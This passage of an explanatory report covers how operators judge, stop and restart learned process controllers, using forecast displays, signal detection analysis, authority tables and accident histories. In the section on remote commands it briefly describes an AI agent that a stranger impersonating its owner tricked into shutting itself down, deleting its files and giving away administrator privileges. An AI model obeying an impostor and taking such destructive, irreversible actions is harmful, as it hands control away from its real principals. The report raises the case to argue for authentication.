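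Replaying forecasts can also miss a faulty gauge. If a gauge drifts and the software keeps adjusting the model to match it, the forecast and the measurements will agree while both are wrong. Detecting the drift takes a second measurement. Luo and colleagues compared the water temperature at a chiller's outlet with the temperature in the shared supply pipe when only that chiller was running, since the two should then have been almost equal. For the example column, a laboratory sample could check the purity.

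### When the assumed feed is wrong

Predictive displays have always depended on assumptions about the future. *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, Warner's early report for NASA, describes a display based on a fast, continuously repeating simulation that uses assumptions about future control inputs and disturbances. Simulating a process under a learned controller still requires guessing the disturbances.

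Replay can show how much of a forecast's error came from this guess. Suppose a forecast for the example column predicted a purity of 98 percent at 11:00 and the actual figure was 96. An engineer reruns the forecast with the feed that actually arrived and gets 96.5 percent. The feed assumption then accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points of error. A better feed schedule from the upstream unit might reduce that part of the error, but retraining the plant model would not.

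The screen should show the assumption next to the forecast, for instance "feed steady at its 10:00 value", so that an operator who knows a change is coming can discount the result. Engineers can also look up how much the feed has changed within an hour over the past year and use that range to run the forecast for a low, a steady and a high feed. Each case needs one forecast for the learned controller and one for the fallback, which makes six runs. At two minutes each on one computer, they would take up 12 minutes of the column's 20-minute time to harm, so the plant would need to run them in parallel or use a faster model. A faster model is usually cruder, and engineers would have to repeat the earlier checks on it.

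### What the operator sees

Mirror Plant, a simulator from the control-system supplier Yokogawa, already shows forecasts in the control room. It predicts the next hour in one to two minutes, depending on the hardware and how much of the plant it covers. Hatsugai, Takano and Iketsuki explain in *HMI of Mirror Plant for Facilitating Forecast of Plant Operation* that the designers worried operators would mistake predicted values for measured ones, because both appear on the same screen.

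The trend display shows the present at the centre, the past on the left, and the future on the right against a different background colour. Parentheses mark values that the simulator has estimated rather than values measured by a gauge. Small circles show the forecast as the simulator computes it, and a solid line shows the previous forecast. Comparing the two helps an operator decide whether to stop the controller, because a sudden difference means that the state of the plant or something in the model has changed.

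A separate window lists predicted alarms. It shows the time left before each alarm as a number and a shrinking bar, and the colour of an icon shows the alarm's importance. The window refreshes after each forecast, and a log keeps earlier predictions, which a plant could use for replay. The trend can also show each quantity's limits, but these differ from a range of uncertainty, and an operator deciding whether to stop a controller needs to see both. Hatsugai and colleagues describe the supplier's own product and report no test with operators.

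Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested predicted alarms in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. They asked 61 chemical engineering students to find the cause of faults on a simulated distillation column, with and without warnings that came about 28 seconds before each alarm on average. With the warnings, the students answered in 124 seconds instead of 144, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy averaged 0.65 out of 1 with the warnings and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

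The 21 best performers were equally accurate with and without warnings, but the score of the 20 weakest fell from 0.46 without warnings to 0.29 with them. The researchers chose these groups by their results on the same tasks, so the fall is only weak evidence that early warnings can lead some people to answer too soon. As Adhitya and colleagues point out, the warnings gave the students the same information earlier, without anything to help them interpret it. A display for an operator stop could also show the controller's planned moves and the forecast for the fallback, which bear directly on the decision whether to stop.

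Displays for predictive controllers have a longer history. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied operators who supervised model predictive control (MPC) programs and found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support them well in monitoring the controller, diagnosing problems or making adjustments. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a typical controller of this kind in a refinery keeps 20 to 30 quantities within limits by adjusting six to eight others, and the old display showed their relationships as a large grid of numbers.

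The redesign put alerts and trends on one overview screen. A small symbol for each quantity showed its value relative to the operator's limits and the engineers' wider limits. The symbol also showed whether the controller was trying to raise the quantity, lower it or return it to a resting value. Operators could also try out a change before making it. Guerlain and colleagues say in their abstract that good design can improve understanding of the automation, but the abstract presents a design case study and reports no test of the new display with operators.

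Industry was slow to adopt such ideas. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (slides by Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) reports that existing tools still rely on awkward, static tables and proposes interactive heatmaps instead. A designer could use the same symbols for limits in a display for a learned controller. Showing the controller's objectives is harder, because its network contains no explicit target for each quantity. The display could instead show each term of the cost function used in training and how it changes over the forecast.

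### Which forecasts to show

The time budget allows an operator five minutes for each forecast. If the controller made a move every five minutes, with one forecast per move, the 144 forecasts would fill a twelve-hour shift. The example column produces a forecast every two minutes, or 360 a shift, so software has to choose which ones to bring to the operator's attention. It can apply three kinds of rule.

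| Rule | Shows a forecast when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | A predicted value crosses a limit | Misses harm that the model cannot predict or that has no limit |
| Model uncertainty | The range of predictions is wide | Misses errors on which all the models agree |
| Departure from usual practice | The controller's moves differ from those normally made in similar conditions | Shows many of the controller's improvements |

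Fixed limits are the easiest for an operator to understand, and they give a definite deadline for acting. They depend on an accurate plant model and on being well placed. Engineers can also account for uncertainty by using BCOOLER's formula to display a forecast when the upper end of its range crosses the limit.

Uncertainty is a good indicator of unfamiliar conditions, where a learned controller is most likely to go wrong. But a wide range doesn't mean the plan is harmful. For example, a planned switch to a rarely made product could trigger this rule for hours.

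A test for departures from usual practice needs no plant model, so it can work even when the controller and the forecast share an error. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the fixed rules to check that it was working properly. In some conditions, BCOOLER cooled the water in its condenser circuit more than the fixed rules would have, which used more energy in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. Such a test would have flagged this useful discovery every time until an engineer reviewed it and added it to the list of accepted practice.

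The example column's idle PID loops copy the actual valve positions to ensure a smooth handover, so comparing the controller with them would always show perfect agreement. The software instead has to compare the controller's moves with records of how the loops ran the column at similar feeds and temperatures.

The rules can also be combined. Suppose each one flags 60 percent of harmful plans and 5 percent of harmless ones, independently of the others. The operator judges only the plans shown, with the usual hit rate of 0.7 and false-stop rate of 0.05. The last two columns are again based on one separate decision an hour.

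| Show a forecast when | Harmful plans shown | Harmless forecasts shown, out of 144 | Gain per decision, p = 0.1% | Gain per decision, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen rule flags it | 60% | about 7 | $160 | $2,050 |
| Any of the three flags it | 94% | about 20 | $185 | $3,135 |
| At least two flag it | 65% | about 1 | $220 | $2,261 |

Waiting for two rules to agree works better when the controller is fairly reliable. A plant with a less reliable controller gains more by showing the operator everything that any rule flags, provided that 20 needless forecasts a shift do not make the operator careless. Real rules would overlap more than the simulated ones, because an unusual move often makes the prediction uncertain too. A plant can measure the overlap from its stored forecasts.

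One problem can trigger a rule in a dozen successive forecasts. The software should group these into a single alert and repeat it only if the predicted harm gets worse or is expected sooner. Adding one or two randomly chosen unflagged forecasts each shift would give engineers some evidence of what the rules miss. If replay shows that recent forecasts have been poor, the software should alert the operator and stop using forecasts to rank plans, while leaving the stop button available.

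## How well operators judge when to stop

Even with a good forecast on the screen, an operator can over-rely on a controller by letting it run when they should stop it, or under-rely on it by stopping it when they should let it run. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of people who supervise AI must measure both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone. An operator who stopped every plan would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful plans.

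Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between levels of oversight. At the simplest level, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, the person detects its errors. At the most demanding, the person corrects the AI when it is wrong and relies on it when it is right, so the two together can do better than either alone. Needless stops cost money, so an operator stop pays for itself only if operators reach that last level.

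Evidence on under-reliance comes mostly from plants, where engineers find that operators have switched off their controllers, while evidence on over-reliance is mostly from experiments, often with students as participants.

### Why operators switch off predictive controllers

Plant operators have been able to switch off model predictive control (MPC) for decades. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Boder describes a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, where the operators had turned off a large optimisation scheme and left it off. Boder found that they had gradually narrowed the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until the program had almost no room to optimise. Boder has seen this problem more often than any other with these controllers.

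The same could happen on the example column. If an operator restricts the steam valve to between 49 and 51 percent open, the learned controller is still running but can barely adjust the steam flow. Its performance drops, which gives the next shift a reason to switch it off. Boder notes that operators sometimes don't realise that their own changes caused the problem.

Some of the other reasons on Boder's list are good. The controller's model may be out of date because the plant now runs at a different feed rate, or engineers may have left out a limit that matters to the operators. Other reasons have little to do with how well the controller works. An operator may have been on leave during the training, or may prefer to run the unit by hand. Operators also tend to switch off a whole controller when only one part of it is causing trouble, so they are more likely to stop a large controller needlessly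 than a small one. A designer can reduce needless stops by letting the operator stop one section at a time, if the fallback can run that section alone.

In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, Ranjan and Kaisare cite Forbes and colleagues, who found that operators often returned to manual control because the controller's moves differed from their own or made no sense to them. Ranjan and Kaisare point out that a correct move can be hard to understand, but that moves can be completely wrong during a fault or disturbance. Operators therefore have good reason to look more closely at an unfamiliar move, but only a weak reason to stop the controller because of it.

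None of these accounts reports how often operators switch controllers off. Boder gives no figures, and Ranjan and Kaisare say that few studies have tried to quantify the difficulties operators have with MPC. The obvious measure is utilisation, the share of available hours for which a controller is switched on. A plant should also record how far operators have narrowed each limit since installation, because a controller whose limits are too tight for it to make any adjustments would still score 100 percent if left on.

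A plant could prevent the narrowing by locking most limits, leaving operators an on-off switch and a few essential settings. Boder says few sites do this. Locking the limits forces engineers to deal with the real problem when operators switch the controller off, but it also stops good operators from using their own ideas. A compromise for a learned controller would be to let operators narrow a limit for a few hours, after which it returns to normal unless someone renews the change. That would keep small restrictions from building up over months.

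### Liveline's overridden policies

The only override rate given here for learned controllers comes from a company that makes them. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Liveline Technologies runs in car-parts factories that process polymers. For each product, the company trains a plant model on factory records and then trains a control policy on that model. The policy must pass automated tests before it reaches the production line.

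In a six-month evaluation at one factory, the company switched off the part of the test score that favours policies close to the operators' usual settings. Operators then overrode 23 percent of the policies, although every policy had met the thresholds for accuracy and for keeping the product within specification.

The 23 percent figure is hard to interpret. The evaluation covered 15 policies, so three overridden policies would be 20 percent and four would be 27 percent, and Gu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. With so few policies, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 55 percent. They also give no override rate for policies scored in the usual way, so the effect of the scoring is unknown. All of them work for Liveline, and the figures come from its internal dashboards.

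The paper also doesn't report whether the overrides were right. The operators may have noticed faults that the tests missed, or rejected good policies because they looked strange. The 23 percent is therefore neither a hit rate nor a false-stop rate. A designer also can't use it in the break-even rule, because it counts policies over six months and the rule counts separate plans.

A needless override at this factory probably did little harm. When operators override a policy, a PID controller takes over without interrupting production. Gu and colleagues compare the two using process capability, the distance from the average product to the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations. Across three factories, process capability averaged 3.05 under PID control and between 3.37 and 3.81 under the learned policies. At 3.05, the average product is about nine standard deviations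 inside the limit, so an hour on PID control would normally spoil very little product.

Liveline's remedy is to choose policies that operators are likely to accept. Its score is

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process capability − 0.5 × departure from usual settings,

where the reward measures how well the policy keeps the simulated process on target and within limits. The company chose the weights by comparing scores with operators' acceptance of policies at one factory, then used the same weights elsewhere.

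This rule makes some sense because a policy that operators switch off brings no benefit, and a plant model trained on past records is usually most accurate near the settings in those records. But the main reason to use a learned controller is that it may find better settings than people have. If the terms are on similar scales, a policy needs about 1.7 extra points of reward for each point by which it departs from the records. BCOOLER's colder condenser water, which saved energy in the chillers, would have lost points under such a rule. The rule also preserves any bad habits in the records.

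As printed, the formula also averages the differences from usual settings before removing their sign, so departures in opposite directions cancel. A policy that set a temperature 5 degrees above the usual setting half the time and 5 degrees below it the other half would score as well on this term as one that copied the operators exactly. Averaging the size of each difference would fix that. A better remedy for unfamiliar moves may be to have engineers review them and explain the useful ones to the operators, which takes more work but keeps the improvement.

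### AI advice in a simulated control room

The most relevant experiments on accepting help from AI used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu and colleagues compared four groups of 23 people on it. The first group had paper procedures and unranked alarms. The second had ranked alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice.

All participants faced the same three upsets. In the first, the pressure controller on a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and caused an alarm flood. The participant had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes.

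Comparing the third and fourth groups shows that the AI advice helped participants recover the plant faster and with fewer alarms in the first two upsets. But the share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three upsets.

The analysis covered 87 participants and included almost a hundred comparisons between groups. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about five comparisons would look significant by chance. The finding that ranked alarms reduced errors during the alarm flood has a p-value of 0.034, so it could be one of these chance results. The evidence that AI advice sped up recovery is much stronger.

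Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed 47 people on the same simulator, although the group sizes they give, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. The AI group reacted and recovered faster, and the two groups brought the plant back to normal about equally well. Eye tracking showed that people with AI advice looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. They also scored lower on situational awareness, which means understanding what is happening and what will happen next. (The paper's abstract says that the results indicate an increase.)

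Lower awareness would be a serious problem for an operator who has to notice when the software is wrong. The experiment could not test this because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so participants could not make the mistake of relying on bad advice.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that many participants with AI advice preferred the on-screen procedures. Some used the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure. When the two seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI, even though the apparent conflict could come from misunderstanding two versions of the same guidance. An operator who sees a forecast next to a written procedure could react the same way.

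One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Making the shutdown button look different from everything around it might prevent that kind of needless stop, which better judgement would not. During the third upset, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none managed to. Operators told to concentrate on the forecast may likewise be unable to when alarms are sounding.

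We can infer little from these results about how experienced operators would do. The participants were mostly students, with an hour of training and an hour of upsets. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists among the study's limitations the lack of control-room operators, the single simulated plant and the absence of long-term measurements. Participants also knew that something had gone wrong and used advice to fix it, whereas an operator looking at a forecast has to decide whether the controller is about to cause trouble in a plant that still seems normal.

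### Experiments on interrupting automation

A limited search found no experiment in which operators saw a forecast of a learned controller's behaviour and decided whether to stop it. The closest match is a gambling task in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025). A computer inflated an on-screen balloon by one pump every tenth of a second, and 51 undergraduates could press the space bar at any time to stop it. A support system of varying reliability warned them that the balloon might burst.

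As with an operator stop, the process continued unless the person acted, and their forecast of harm was imperfect. But each balloon lasted only seconds, and the participant was waiting for a reason to stop, whereas an operator may have seen thousands of harmless forecasts since the last harmful one.

Experiments on drones have a similar limitation. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched ten 40-second flights. A sound signalled that the drone needed help, and the video stopped ten seconds later. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), also on drone oversight, acknowledges that all ten of its flights ended in a critical situation, whereas a real overseer should see few. Without uneventful flights, an experiment can't show how often people would intervene needlessly.

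For overseers of AI agents, a failure that looks normal may be the hardest to catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with interviews in which people said they often decided whether to check an AI's work by seeing whether it appeared to function. They also said an obvious failure could make them start paying attention again. The main experiment therefore used two kinds of failure, one with a visible sign and one without. In a plant, a forecast that crosses a red limit line is a visible failure. If all the lines stay within their limits but the plan will upset another unit on the same boiler, nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look closer.

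Prompts can help if they are rare. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) studied people deciding whether to take over from an automated vehicle. Their decisions improved when software beeped at the moments it predicted they were likely to need help. In interviews, participants said the beeps made them think more but should be kept to a manageable number. On the example column, an alert triggered by an automatic check would serve the same purpose.

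### Two plausible misjudgements

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode automatic emergency pumps that were working correctly. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping from the reactor. The pumps started about two minutes after the trouble began and added roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the operators then saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. They had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was left without water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not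 reduced the flow.

The Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* disputes how much of this was the operators' fault. It argues that they followed their training, and that their mistakes came after the plant had entered conditions its designers had not understood. The commission also says that the operators were conditioned to maintain the level, so the two accounts agree on the main point for a designer, which is that the operators applied a rule that worked in normal conditions. More practice with the same rule would have made them more confident but would not have corrected their mistakes.

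The clue was that the pressure had fallen sharply while the level was still rising. A forecast might not have revealed the mistake, because a plant model that assumed the valve was closed would have predicted that the tank was about to overfill, supporting the operators' decision. The model would also have predicted a higher pressure than the gauges showed, so a display that highlighted this difference could have been more useful than the forecast.

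An operator could easily have misjudged BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint in the same way. The setpoint corrected for a chiller sensor that read too high, but an operator who knew only that the supplied water had a 45°F limit could reasonably have concluded that the controller was about to exceed it.

Always trusting the controller in such cases would be no better, because the same setpoint would have been a real breach if the sensors had agreed. The operator needs to see the predicted temperature in the supply pipe next to its limit, and a comparison of the two sensors. Stopping BCOOLER needlessly would have used some extra energy for about an hour, while reducing the emergency cooling destroyed a reactor. This difference is a strong reason to give operators easy control over the learned controller but not over the safety system.

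### The ability to judge and the readiness to stop

An operator can miss harmful plans because they look like harmless ones, or because the operator wants more evidence before acting. These problems have different remedies. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating the two problems with signal detection theory, which was developed for decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present.

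Suppose each forecast gives the operator an impression of how bad the plan is. Harmful plans tend to look worse, but the two groups overlap. The operator stops every plan that looks worse than some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless plans, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, so a higher criterion means a more reluctant operator. If the impressions in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the hit rate h and the false-stop rate f are enough to calculate both:

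sensitivity: d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

criterion: c = −½ [Z(h) + Z(f)]

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The example column's operator has h = 0.7 and f = 0.05, so Z(h) is 0.52 and Z(f) is −1.64. Sensitivity is therefore 2.17 and the criterion is 0.56, which means the operator is somewhat reluctant to stop.

How reluctant an operator should be to stop a plan depends on the costs. The operator should stop any plan whose chance of harm is above C/(L + C), which is also the break-even share of justified stops. On the example column that threshold is one in 26, so the operator should stop some plans that are probably harmless, which many people would find unnatural. If one plan in a hundred were harmful and the column's operator waited until harm was more likely than not, the hit rate would fall to 15 percent and the average gain per forecast would fall from about 2,500 dollars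 to 740.

The table compares four operators. The second and third have the same sensitivity as the first but different criteria, and the fourth has a higher sensitivity but the same criterion as the first.

| Operator | Hit rate | False-stop rate | Gain per forecast, p = 0.1% | Gain per forecast, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 5% | −$649 | $2,510 |
| Readier to stop | 85% | 13% | −$2,097 | $1,738 |
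| More reluctant | 27% | 0.3% | $81 | $1,293 |
| Better at telling plans apart | 78% | 2.9% | −$190 | $3,328 |

When one plan in a hundred is harmful, the original operator's criterion for stopping is already close to the best one. When only one in a thousand is harmful, the same operator loses money. An equally able operator who is more reluctant to stop the controller makes a small profit, but misses nearly three quarters of the harmful plans. A low hit rate may therefore be the right response to a reliable controller rather than a sign of carelessness, but it also means that the designer can't count on the operator to catch many harmful plans.

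Operators need to know roughly how often the controller does harm to judge how readily they should stop it. Engineers should tell them when that rate may have changed, for instance after retraining or when the plant enters unfamiliar conditions. In both cases, operators have good reason to stop the controller on weaker evidence than usual.

The two measures also help explain changes in operators' decisions. If a new display raises both the hit rate and the false-stop rate, it has probably made operators more willing to stop the controller. If the hit rate rises and the false-stop rate falls, operators have become better at telling harmful plans from harmless ones. Both changes would look like improvements if the plant recorded only the number of harmful plans stopped.

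### What changes ability and what changes readiness

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how a display can change readiness without changing ability. In an experiment, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some people had no help. Others saw an AI recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time, either alone or with further information, and one group could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

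The recommendations had no significant effect on sensitivity, but people who saw them needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion for saying so fell by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence alone kept about the same criterion as those with no help, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

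If the column operator's criterion fell by 0.34, the hit rate would rise from 70 to 81 percent and the false-stop rate from 5 to about 10 percent. But word puzzles are very different from a distillation column, and a display that often recommended letting the controller run might instead make operators more reluctant to stop it. The practical advice is to start by showing the forecasts for the controller and the fallback, and to test any recommendation before adding it.

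Explanations carry a similar risk. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. The person and AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. To improve sensitivity, a display has to add information that differs between good and bad plans, such as the disagreement between two sensors.

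Training can improve sensitivity if people find out whether they were right. Benk and Miller gave feedback on the first ten puzzles but not on the next ten, and every group had higher sensitivity in the second set. People who knew more about the task also had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. Experienced operators may therefore recognise harmful plans better than beginners do but be just as easily swayed by a recommendation.

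A working plant gives operators very little feedback on their decisions about when to stop the controller. Harmful plans are rare, and after a stop nobody sees what the controller would have done. Operators can get more practice in a week on a simulator that mixes harmful and harmless plans and shows the outcome after each decision. Harmful plans will be far more common on the simulator than in the real plant, which could leave operators too ready to stop, so the trainer should tell them how rare such plans normally are.

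The effect of workload is less certain. A busy operator checks fewer measurements, which probably reduces sensitivity, but the formaldehyde experiments did not measure sensitivity and readiness separately. Workload could make operators either more or less ready to stop a plan. One operator may let a doubtful plan run because there is no time to study it, and another may stop it to have one less thing to worry about. Boder's experience suggests that operators are likely to switch off a controller that does not make their work easier.

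Incentives mainly affect how readily operators stop the controller. If a manager questions every stop but never asks about a plan the operator allowed, operators will learn to leave the controller alone. If the company blames them for every missed warning, they will stop it too often. Neither policy helps them recognise a harmful plan, except perhaps by making them look more carefully. An operator can save money even when most stops are needless. A manager who reviews a stop on the example column should therefore ask whether the operator had reason to see at least a one-in-26 chance of harm, and should ask the same about some of the plans the operator let run.

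## Who may stop, who may restart, and what the law requires

An operator who judges a forecast correctly still needs the authority to act on it, and has to believe that using it will not get them fired. The law requires some AI systems to have a way to be stopped, but it mostly leaves companies to decide who may use it and who may restart the system.

### Who may stop the controller

The operator at the control panel should be able to stop the learned controller without a supervisor's approval. The operator sees the forecast and knows what is happening on site. On a quiet shift, the operator of the example column has 3.5 minutes to spare, hardly enough to find a supervisor and explain the problem.

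California's safety rule for oil refineries divides authority in a way that other plants could copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt dangerous systems, traces this part of the rule to a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. In the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, the qualified operator in charge of a unit may shut down all or part of it because of a process safety hazard. Any other employee, including a contractor's, may recommend a shutdown to that operator. Everyone may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.

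The California rule concerns shutting down the process, which is riskier than switching two valves to PID loops. A plant with a sound fallback can therefore authorize more people, such as the shift supervisor, to stop the controller than to shut down the unit. A field worker who notices something wrong should normally radio the operator, who can see whether the fallback is ready.

Railways treat passengers' warnings in a similar way. Perez explains that on current British trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform if stopping in a tunnel would be worse. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A plant that lets staff ask for a stop should answer them quickly.

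A remote engineer may know that the same controller has just failed at another site, but not that a maintenance crew has opened a bypass valve at this one. If the fallback is ready, the engineer should be able to switch to it immediately, with an alert in the control room. If it isn't, the software should turn the command into an urgent request to the operator. The same arrangement is appropriate for the controller's vendor, who may be the first to learn of a defect but has a commercial interest in keeping the product running.

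Remote commands also need authentication. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. On the example column, an attacker who could only switch control to the PID loops would mostly waste money, but one who could restart a controller that the operator had stopped might do much more damage. The restart switch should therefore work only from the site. Similarly, BCOOLER's developers could disable it, but only Trane could switch it back on.

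### One person or two

A second opinion should reduce mistakes. Suppose the example column has two operators, each with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-stop rate of 5 percent, and their errors are independent. The table compares four rules. Under the last rule, only one operator judges the forecasts and can stop the controller alone. The other then takes 15 minutes to review each stop and restarts the controller if the plan was harmless.

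| Rule | Hit rate | False-stop rate | Gain per forecast, p = 0.1% | Gain per forecast, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 70% | 5% | −$649 | $2,510 |
| Either of two may stop | 91% | 9.75% | −$1,493 | $2,620 |
| Both must agree to stop | 49% | 0.25% | $195 | $2,401 |
| One stops, a colleague reviews | 70% | 5% | $100 | $3,253 |

Requiring agreement prevents nearly all needless stops, which makes it attractive when the controller is reliable. But the table's figures apply only if both operators decide in time. If the second operator begins only after the first has finished, that adds five minutes and brings the total on a quiet shift to 21.5 minutes, by which time the impure product is already in the tank.

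A review after the stop avoids that problem because the PID loops run the column in the meantime. It cuts the cost of a needless stop from $20,000 to $5,000. These figures hold only if the reviewer is always right, so the real gain would be smaller. Two people looking at the same misleading forecast will tend to make the same mistake, so the reviewer should check something else, such as a second gauge or a laboratory sample.

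### What evidence a stop needs

On the example column, an operator should stop any plan with more than a one-in-26 chance of harm. That is far short of proof, so a rule that required operators to prove a plan would cause harm before stopping it would prevent many worthwhile stops.

Existing rules set different thresholds for stopping a process. California's refers to a process safety hazard, which would not cover impure product that endangers nobody. London's railway byelaws, which Perez quotes, punish anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Reasonable cause is closer to what a plant needs. The operator should be free to stop the controller whenever they have reason to think the fallback might do better, and a sentence in the log afterwards is enough.

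The rule should let operators stop the controller without first identifying the cause of a problem, because people asked for a cause under time pressure are likely to give a familiar one. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, warned of high pressure in the equipment. Perez cites the Chemical Safety Board's finding that staff blamed a long-standing problem with condensate, when the real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan. Its release killed four workers.

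### Who may overrule a stop

Nobody should be able to block an operator's stop or immediately reverse it. A supervisor who disagrees can ask for a restart under the normal procedure, with the fallback running the plant while they discuss it. If the fallback cannot keep the plant under control, the operator needs the authority to begin a sequenced shutdown, since returning to a suspect controller may be no safer.

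The company must also make clear who holds the authority at any moment. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the ship's master took charge in an emergency. The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation found that authority did not pass to the master immediately when the explosions began in April 2010. The master asked the manager for permission to activate the emergency disconnect, which was meant to separate the rig from the well. The Coast Guard concluded that confusion over who was in charge may have affected the decision to use it. The disconnect failed when the crew tried it, so clearer authority might not have saved the rig.

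A control room has similar gaps at shift changes and when the operator leaves the panel. The outgoing operator should keep the authority until the incoming one accepts it aloud, and anyone who covers the panel, even for ten minutes, should have it during that time.

### Should restarting be harder than stopping?

A mistaken restart can bring back the harmful plan, while a mistaken stop on the example column usually reduces performance somewhat. Managers also want a restart most when the plant is losing money on the fallback, which is a good reason to make someone check before restarting. Emergency stop buttons already follow this principle, since resetting one must not start the machine.

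Permission to restart can depend on whether corrections have removed the risk, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019 on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez points out that the order had no end date and did not make the return to service depend on completing the accident investigation.

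A plant can apply the same test on a smaller scale. If the operator stopped the controller because of a feed change that has now passed, a new forecast may be enough. If the operator suspected a gauge, someone has to check the gauge. If the controller itself behaved strangely, the engineer responsible for it should find out why.

The argument against a difficult restart is that it makes every stop more expensive. Suppose only a day-shift engineer may restart the controller on the example column, and the average wait is eight hours. Each stop then loses another seven hours of performance, worth 140,000 dollars. This raises the cost of a needless stop from 20,000 to 160,000 dollars and, if the controller would have behaved well in the later hours, cuts what a justified stop saves from 500,000 to 360,000 dollars.

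The stop then breaks even when there is one harmful plan for about every 32 harmless ones, instead of one for every 350. An operator who weighed the costs correctly would also wait until the chance of harm was nearly one in three. A strict restart rule can therefore prevent the stops it was meant to protect. The remedy is to keep the check, have someone on site at all hours who can carry it out, and call in the engineer only when the controller or the plant model is suspect.

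One workable division of authority is as follows.

| Person | Stop the controller | Block or reverse a stop | Restart the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel operator | Yes, alone | No | Yes, if a second qualified person agrees |
| Shift supervisor | Yes, alone | No | May be that second person |
| Other staff on site | Ask the operator | No | No |
| Remote engineer | Yes, if the fallback is ready | No | Must agree if the controller or plant model is suspect |
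| Vendor | Yes, if the fallback is ready | No | Gives advice only |

Someone also has to look after the plant between the stop and the restart. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. Nobody made sure that the parked train would stay in place, and it rolled into the town, where 47 people died. After an operator stop, the panel operator should be explicitly responsible for confirming that the fallback has taken over and is holding the plant.

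### Why people do not use their authority

Formal authority to stop is often not enough to make people stop. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project on unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway without meeting the conditions for a safe landing. Pilots can abandon the landing and try again, and are instructed to, but they do so in only about 3 percent of cases.

The Piper Alpha disaster shows how concern for production can influence the decision to stop. An explosion set fire to this North Sea oil platform on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, fed oil into the same pipeline system and kept producing after the fire began, Claymore for about an hour. Their production probably helped to keep oil flowing back into the fire. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) concluded that both platforms should have shut down earlier and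 that their senior staff had not been prepared for such an emergency. The managers had the authority to stop production, but a shutdown was expensive, and Claymore's manager spent time consulting the company onshore.

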